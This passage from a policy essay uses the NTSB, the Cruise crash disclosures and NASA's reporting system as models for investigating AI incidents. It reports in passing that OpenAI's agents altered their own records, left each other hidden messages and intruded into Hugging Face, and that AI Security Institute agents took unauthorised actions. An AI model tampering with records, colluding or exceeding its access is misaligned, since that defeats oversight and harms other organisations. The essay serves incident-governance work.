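The parties bring knowledge that the board could not keep on staff, such as how a particular engine control behaves. In return, they learn the facts early and can fix their products. The board can remove a party that breaks the rules. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published its own claims about the crash during the investigation. Tesla said it had chosen to leave. The board continued without Tesla and announced the probable cause in February 2020, nearly two years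 after the crash.

Federal law also forbids anyone to use the board's analysis or its finding of probable cause in a lawsuit for damages, though victims can still use the investigators' factual reports. An engineer can therefore help the board understand a design flaw without contributing to conclusions that could be used in such a lawsuit. This does not show whether similar protections would make AI companies more open.

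The board's independence from the regulator matters as much as its independence from industry, because a regulator that leads an investigation may have to investigate its own failures. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB concluded that the FAA had caused the accident by letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from planes, and by failing to act on recommendations to move them (Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

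The model's main weakness is that nobody has to follow the board's advice. WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’* (2026) reports that the NTSB has recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry equipment that receives the locations of nearby aircraft. A bill to require it passed the Senate unanimously but fell one vote short in the House, and the two chambers were still negotiating in July 2026. Even after a law passes, some changes must wait for the FAA to write rules. Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026) reports that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators the risk remains in the meantime.

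### What AI could copy

The founder of the AI Incident Database credits much of aviation's safety record to studying every accident, but warns that AI differs from aviation in important ways. Three of those differences affect how an investigation can work.

Evidence of an AI incident can be harder to preserve than aircraft wreckage because it is spread over several companies and some of it may expire within 30 days. However, investigators can copy digital records exactly and run the same model again. METR could not rerun OpenAI's research model because the company had deactivated it. Taking the model out of use was sensible containment. A rule for AI should allow that but require the developer to keep a copy that investigators can run under supervision.

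Airliners carry flight recorders built to a common standard. Unlike aircraft, OpenAI's agents tried to alter their records, and succeeded on a small scale. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as carefully as their most critical security systems.

The slow pace of aviation investigations may be their hardest feature to reproduce. The 2025 collision was the worst US air disaster since 2001, so the board could spend a year on it. Aircraft types also fly for decades, so a late finding is still useful. Findings about an AI model may be out of date after a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eight days after the two reports on the Hugging Face intrusion came out. Findings about an organisation last longer, because a company that can't get a warning to its security leaders will have the same problem with its next model.

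An AI board would therefore have to publish in stages, as the NTSB often does. The NTSB published its preliminary findings six weeks after the 2025 collision, long before it determined the cause, and urged the FAA to keep helicopters off one route whenever planes were using certain runways.

The party system suits AI well because the evidence is scattered across organisations. In the Hugging Face case, a board could have made OpenAI, Hugging Face, the software vendor JFrog and the cloud company Modal parties to the investigation and examined their records together from the start. It could also have settled why OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines differ by several hours. The separation from government is also worth copying. When agents run by Britain's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions in July 2026, an outside board would have been better placed than the institute to judge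 whether the institute's instructions were at fault.

### The proposals of 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion led to several proposals for better investigations. GovAI published a brief in September with seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
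4. Make it easier to tell whose agent is responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry.

Better attribution could have shortened the week in which Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. The last recommendation addresses the NTSB's weakness by requiring someone to check that the repairs were made. The third recommendation depends most on its details, because "sufficiently serious" could mean a handful of cases a year or hundreds.

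METR's proposal, published on 28 July, would have companies log every case in which an agent clearly acts against its user's or developer's intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly. According to The Decoder, the investigators would first establish what the agent did, what safeguards were active, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

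METR's researchers began work at OpenAI the day after METR published this. They answered much of the first set of questions, but OpenAI's terms excluded the causes in training and the planned fixes, the two things other developers most need to know about if they train models in similar ways.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading developer give a team of outside "embedded evaluators" continuous access similar to an employee's, so that they are in place before anything goes wrong. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic has committed to this, and Perez notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay on the day it appeared. Amodei concedes that published reports can't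 replace this access. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but he says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Embedding evaluators in AI companies could help with incidents. An evaluator inside OpenAI in late May might have seen the first message board and asked why nobody had told the security leaders. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". An evaluator who already knows the systems and staff could also begin an investigation on the first day.

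Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't send them away, whereas embedded evaluators need the company's agreement, at least until governments require them, as Amodei wants. Payment is also a problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Anthropic acknowledges it has not settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and is discussing pilots with non-profits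 that would use their own money.

In Congress, the bill closest to an NTSB for AI is Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a five-member board that could issue subpoenas but not regulations, and would have to publish its findings. The board could examine near misses and regulators' oversight failures, and would run a voluntary, anonymised near-miss reporting system. Its remit would be cybersecurity incidents, so it could probably investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, but not a hiring system that rejects disabled applicants or a sepsis model that misses patients.

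*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bill that would also add safeguards for AI agents in federal agencies. An earlier US board for reviewing cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, started work in 2022 without the power to compel evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into phone networks. A board that Congress creates should have subpoena power and members whom a department can't dismiss at will.

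Other bills deal with audits rather than incident investigations. Senator Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require independent audits. Representative Lieu's office describes a House bill that would have auditors accredited by the Commerce Department check the security of the most powerful models. Such audits might prevent some incidents, but someone would still have to investigate those that occur.

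Arnold and Llerena propose a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would investigate only when clear triggers are met, limit each investigation to the incident itself, and have priority over other agencies so that a company doesn't face several inquiries at once. The limit on scope needs an exception for earlier events of the same kind, such as the messages that OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other since May.

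### Secrets, scarce experts and urgent repairs

CNA reports that companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could carry secrets to rivals. When METR and Redwood researchers reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August, they worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, although they expect more openness in future.

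Secrecy about the redactions goes too far, because readers then can't tell whether a summary is missing a trade secret or an embarrassing fact. The NTSB has a better rule for cockpit voice recordings. Its investigators hear the whole recording. The law forbids the board to release the audio, but it publishes a transcript of the parts relevant to the accident. An AI board could treat reasoning traces the same way, deciding what was relevant after hearing the company's objections.

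The shortage of experts is harder to solve. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes the step but says six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents.

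The Hugging Face investigation had about 72 very long transcripts per researcher per day on site, so OpenAI's own models did most of the reading. Wijk told reporters that these models tended to be "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. A board would need its own tools, preferably models from several developers, so that it doesn't rely mainly on a company's own models to investigate that company.

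The party system would ease the shortage, because the developer's engineers would explain the AI system and the board's staff would check their explanations. But the board would still need people who can tell when an explanation is wrong.

An investigation could also delay urgent repairs if a company had to leave everything untouched until the investigators arrived. It doesn't have to. In early July OpenAI preserved the compromised server's storage and still had a rebuilt server running within two days. For the first three days, the work could divide like this:

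- The developer stops the activity, copies the logs and records the exact model versions. It writes down what it observed separately from what it thinks happened, so that an early theory doesn't turn into the official account.
- An outside evaluator gets secure access to test that theory. The evaluator can recommend safeguards, or refer the case to an authority that can order them.
- Public officials decide matters that affect more than one company, such as whether to warn other developers or halt access to a model.
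- By the third day, someone tells the public whether the system is still running, who is investigating, and when to expect more news.

Current law gives little help in deciding who should lead. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again. Restart rules matter here because agents were back on the internet a day after OpenAI restarted its tests.

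METR's fear that companies will stop inviting outsiders is a serious concern. A board with legal powers could investigate the worst incidents without an invitation, but a company might describe an incident as minor to avoid the board. Facts that others can see, such as a death or an agent's entry into another organisation's systems, should therefore trigger an investigation. Hugging Face could then have asked for one itself, even before it knew whose agents were responsible. The developer or the product's regulator would handle incidents below that threshold. For example, the product-safety authority would handle the lodger's burn.

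Until such a board exists, an invited investigation is the quickest way for outsiders to see a developer's records. Companies could make these investigations more credible by agreeing the terms before the next incident. The investigators should choose the dates and questions, trace the problem back to earlier events of the same kind, and mark every redaction in the published report. They should also be free to say what they asked for and did not get.

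## Why do parties withhold information, and what makes them share it?

Most AI incidents will never be investigated by anyone with legal powers, so what anyone learns from them depends on what companies and their staff choose to disclose. After the lodger was burned in the heater case, the retailer, the software firm and the model's developer all have reasons to say little. To judge a reason, it helps to ask whether partial disclosure, such as removing names or showing the records to one trusted person, would protect the same interest. If it would, withholding everything mainly protects the company.

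### Reasons for keeping quiet

The retailer's first worry is a lawsuit. Its lawyer will probably tell staff not to discuss fault, and its liability insurer may forbid it to admit fault without permission. That is fair, since nobody knows the cause yet. But giving the software firm the forty conversations is not an admission of fault, and it could prevent another burn. The retailer may also be reluctant because the conversations are private, but staff can remove names and addresses before sending them.

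Legal privilege keeps communications between clients and their lawyers confidential, so that clients can be frank when they ask for advice. It generally doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an activity log is still an ordinary business record after someone emails it to a lawyer. But a company can stretch the privilege by having its lawyers commission the technical investigation and then treating the findings as legal advice.

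The software firm may have signed contracts that forbid it to reveal the developer's technical details or name its own clients. These clauses have ordinary commercial uses, but the firm could have asked for a safety exception. It also knows that it may lose some clients if it warns them all. Reputation is the weakest reason for silence, because a company is entitled to correct false reports about itself but not to keep customers by hiding a danger from them.

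The developer has better reasons to withhold information, because its training methods are valuable and a description of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. These reasons justify limiting who sees the details and for how long, but not hiding which model version was running. Competition law is also a concern, because rivals who exchange prices or product plans may be breaking it. The Frontier Model Forum built legal and technical arrangements to let its members share safety information without breaching competition law or exposing their intellectual property, and other companies could do the same.

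Employees may keep quiet because they fear for their jobs, especially if they approved the change that caused the fault. That fear is legitimate, and only the employer or the law can remove it. Users may keep quiet because a conversation is embarrassing or because they ignored a warning. Victims who accept a settlement may have to promise not to talk about it.

### What Cruise knew and whom it told

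Several of these motives played a part after a robotaxi crash in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The driverless car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told the authorities. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. According to its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator and made public, an engineer told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. that the car had apparently moved with the woman beneath it. By 6:28 a.m. staff had a 45-second video of the dragging. More than 100 employees had heard about it before Cruise's first meeting with officials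 that morning.

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for the whole accident and left out the other driver. Those stories were wrong, and Cruise had video to prove it. But when the leaders learned of the dragging, they decided not to update the company's public statement. Staff kept showing reporters a video that ended at the moment of impact and telling them that the car had stopped immediately, and this continued into the afternoon.

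| Recipient | What Cruise provided on 3 October | How the recipient learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | The shortened video and the false statement | *Forbes* reported it on 6 October, citing a local politician |
| NHTSA | A meeting in which the video failed; the full video later that day | By watching the full video |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A meeting; the two sides dispute which video Cruise played | From another government agency |
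| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, played up to half a dozen times | By watching it and asking questions that afternoon |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | From the video Cruise sent on 19 October |

Staff preparing for the NHTSA meeting called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to their notes. They planned to play the full video and wait for questions. When a poor internet connection disrupted the video, nobody told NHTSA what it had missed.

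The written reports to NHTSA went wrong in another way. On the form, NHTSA asked for a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report, and a lawyer who did know suggested changes but didn't add it. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the crash and on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, referring only to her condition, and the paralegal filed a report saying nothing had changed. Cruise first described the dragging to NHTSA in a written crash report on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

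The Frontier Model Forum warns that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports. Cruise had one day to file its first report, but it knew the missing fact before it started writing, so the deadline did not cause the omission.

### What the reviews found, and what silence cost

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone intended to mislead the regulators.

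Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise also hired, found that just before the impact the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software recorded a side collision instead of a frontal one. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after this kind of side collision and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. Exponent also found that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting her. That finding favoured Cruise, but the company's silence drew attention away from it. The public copy of Exponent's report omits some material, including several table titles, to protect confidential business information.

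In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the deal, under which prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Cruise met its terms. Cruise's admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion on intent. An admission in a settlement is not a court's finding, but it is a good reason not to treat a review commissioned by the company as conclusive about motive. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, had already pointed out that GM was also Quinn Emanuel's client and that the report left out GM's internal discussions. State regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise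 Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

The fines were small:

- The utilities commission collected $112,500, its maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days of withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reports. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission told it to explain why it should not pay more.
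- NHTSA's *Consent Order* imposed $1.5 million for the two incomplete reports.
- The criminal fine was $500,000.

Cruise's fines come to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that SFist says the company paid the injured woman. Losing its permit hurt Cruise much more. The DMV suspended the permit on 24 October 2023, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing its cost and growing competition.

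The DMV might have suspended Cruise's permit even if the company had been candid at the first meeting. It gave two grounds for the suspension, the car's unsafe behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it, and candour would have removed only the second. But Cruise would probably have avoided the fines and the criminal charge.

The consent order also required Cruise to give NHTSA regular figures on miles driven and known traffic violations, but it did not apply to other companies such as Waymo.

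### How aviation gets people to report their own mistakes

Cruise's staff had little to gain personally from volunteering the worst fact about their company, whereas American aviation gives individuals a reason to speak up. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

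The FAA wanted to collect such warnings. It recognised that people would not trust an agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains, and asked NASA to act as a go-between. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out how it works:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a report.
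2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If they need more detail, an analyst may phone the reporter.
3. Staff remove anything that identifies the reporter, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and eventually destroy the original.
4. If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts someone who can fix it, such as an airport. NASA can't order a repair.
5. Selected reports, without names, go into a public database.

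The reporter gets limited protection in return. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that reveal incompetence. A separate regulation, quoted in NASA (2016), bars the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

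People clearly use ASRS. It received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026.

The evidence that reporting makes flying safer is weaker. Some repairs are easy to trace to reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread. NASA also says ASRS contributed to larger changes, such as the 1981 rule against crew distractions during critical parts of a flight. But NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented, and its *ASRS Database Online* warns that it does not verify the reports. The number of reports doesn't measure safety either. It fell by 39% between 2019 and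 2020, almost certainly because the pandemic grounded so many flights.

### Why a company is not like a pilot

Pilots mainly fear losing their licences, and the FAA's promise directly addresses that fear. An AI developer may worry more about lawsuits, customers and competitors, and a regulator can't remove those worries. Removing names also protects pilots better, because there are so many of them. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a detailed account of an incident could identify the developer even without its name. A pilot can also file a report alone, while a company's report may pass through lawyers and public-relations staff who have reasons to shorten it.

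An AI version of ASRS would therefore suit individuals and small deployers best. A worker at one of the software firm's 200 client shops could report the heater advice without revealing which shop it was. An engineer who saw agents leaving each other messages could also report it, but would need stronger protection because fewer people could have written the report.

ASRS's practice of destroying original reports would need to change for AI incidents, because investigators may have to ask the reporter for logs later. The intermediary should keep the reporter's contact details under seal and immediately remind the reporter to preserve the evidence.

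### Safe harbours and confidential filing

Safe harbours offer companies a similar bargain to the one pilots get. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the US think tank IAPS, proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. If the scheme is voluntary, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. GovAI suggests trying safe harbours out first, which is sensible because nobody yet knows how AI companies would respond.

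A safe harbour should follow the FAA's exceptions. A company that promptly reports a near miss could avoid a regulatory fine for it, but the protection should not cover concealment, deliberate violations or serious injuries. Victims should also keep their right to compensation, or the lodger would lose out because the retailer reported the failure. These rules would not have excused Cruise's incomplete reports, nor should they. Prosecutors did credit Cruise for publishing its internal investigation and sharing some privileged documents, so late cooperation can still earn some leniency.

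Confidential filing protects trade secrets, and California already exempts AI incident reports from its public-records law. But confidentiality should cover particular details rather than whole events. NHTSA had Cruise's full video within a day, while the public still had the false account. An authority could publish what happened, which system was involved and whether it is still running, and withhold the technical cause until the company has repaired the flaw.

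### Protecting employees who speak up

California's SB 53 bars developers of the most capable models from using contracts or retaliation to silence employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's AI rules or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to officers and directors at least every quarter.

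These protections are useful but narrow. An OpenAI employee who wanted to report the agents' message board in May 2026 might have struggled to show a danger large enough to qualify. The section doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, and it probably doesn't cover outside contractors, who can be the first to know. At the Cruise crash, a contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. Cruise didn't interview its remote assistants, one of whom had seen and heard the bumps, until more than a week later. By the time Quinn Emanuel tried to speak to some of these workers, Cruise had laid them off, and several declined or did not reply.

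A better law would cover contractors and protect workers who report any serious safety problem on reasonable grounds, even if it turns out to be harmless. The anonymous channel is the easiest part for other companies to copy. It would help most when a warning stalls inside a company, provided someone outside the reporter's team has to answer it.

### Contracts that make companies exchange logs

Most of the heater case falls outside these laws, so contracts have to do the work. The retailer has little bargaining power, but an industry group could write standard terms for everyone. They should cover at least the following:

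- *Trigger:* any credible report of harm or a dangerous answer, whether or not anyone has broken the contract.
- *Preservation:* each company stops deleting the relevant records within hours of a notice.
- *Exchange:* within a few days, the deployer sends the conversations, its settings and its recent changes. The supplier sends the matching logs, the model version and its own recent changes.
- *Limits:* names come out first, and recipients use the records only to investigate and repair the fault.
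- *No admission:* handing over records does not concede fault.
- *Onward warning:* either company may tell an authority, and the supplier must warn other customers who may have the same fault.

The software firm also needs matching terms with the model's developer, because it can't pass on records it has no right to obtain. Once the EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 25 will require providers of those systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and technical access the providers need. This won't help the retailer, because its customer-service agent isn't high-risk.

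### Can confidential sharing replace reporting?

The Frontier Model Forum worries that reporting duties discourage sharing. A law can address this by making the duty depend only on the event. If an AI agent breaks into another company, its developer should have to report the break-in whether or not it has told the Forum, and telling the Forum about a lesser problem should create no new duty. Aviation already works this way. Airlines must report accidents to the authorities, while the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes voluntary, confidential reports and excludes accidents. Those voluntary reports have still grown from hundreds to thousands a month. This shows that compulsory and confidential reporting can coexist, though it doesn't prove that developers would keep sharing, since pilots are not companies.

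Confidential sharing on its own leaves too many people out. The airline whose crew narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 shared the lesson only with its own pilots. The Forum's agreement reaches further, to six competing companies, but regulators, hospitals and shops still can't see what those companies learn. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how members carry out and use the agreement. The Forum could publish its lessons without naming the companies involved, as NASA does with pilots. Companies would still need to report serious incidents to an authority that can question them and warn the public.
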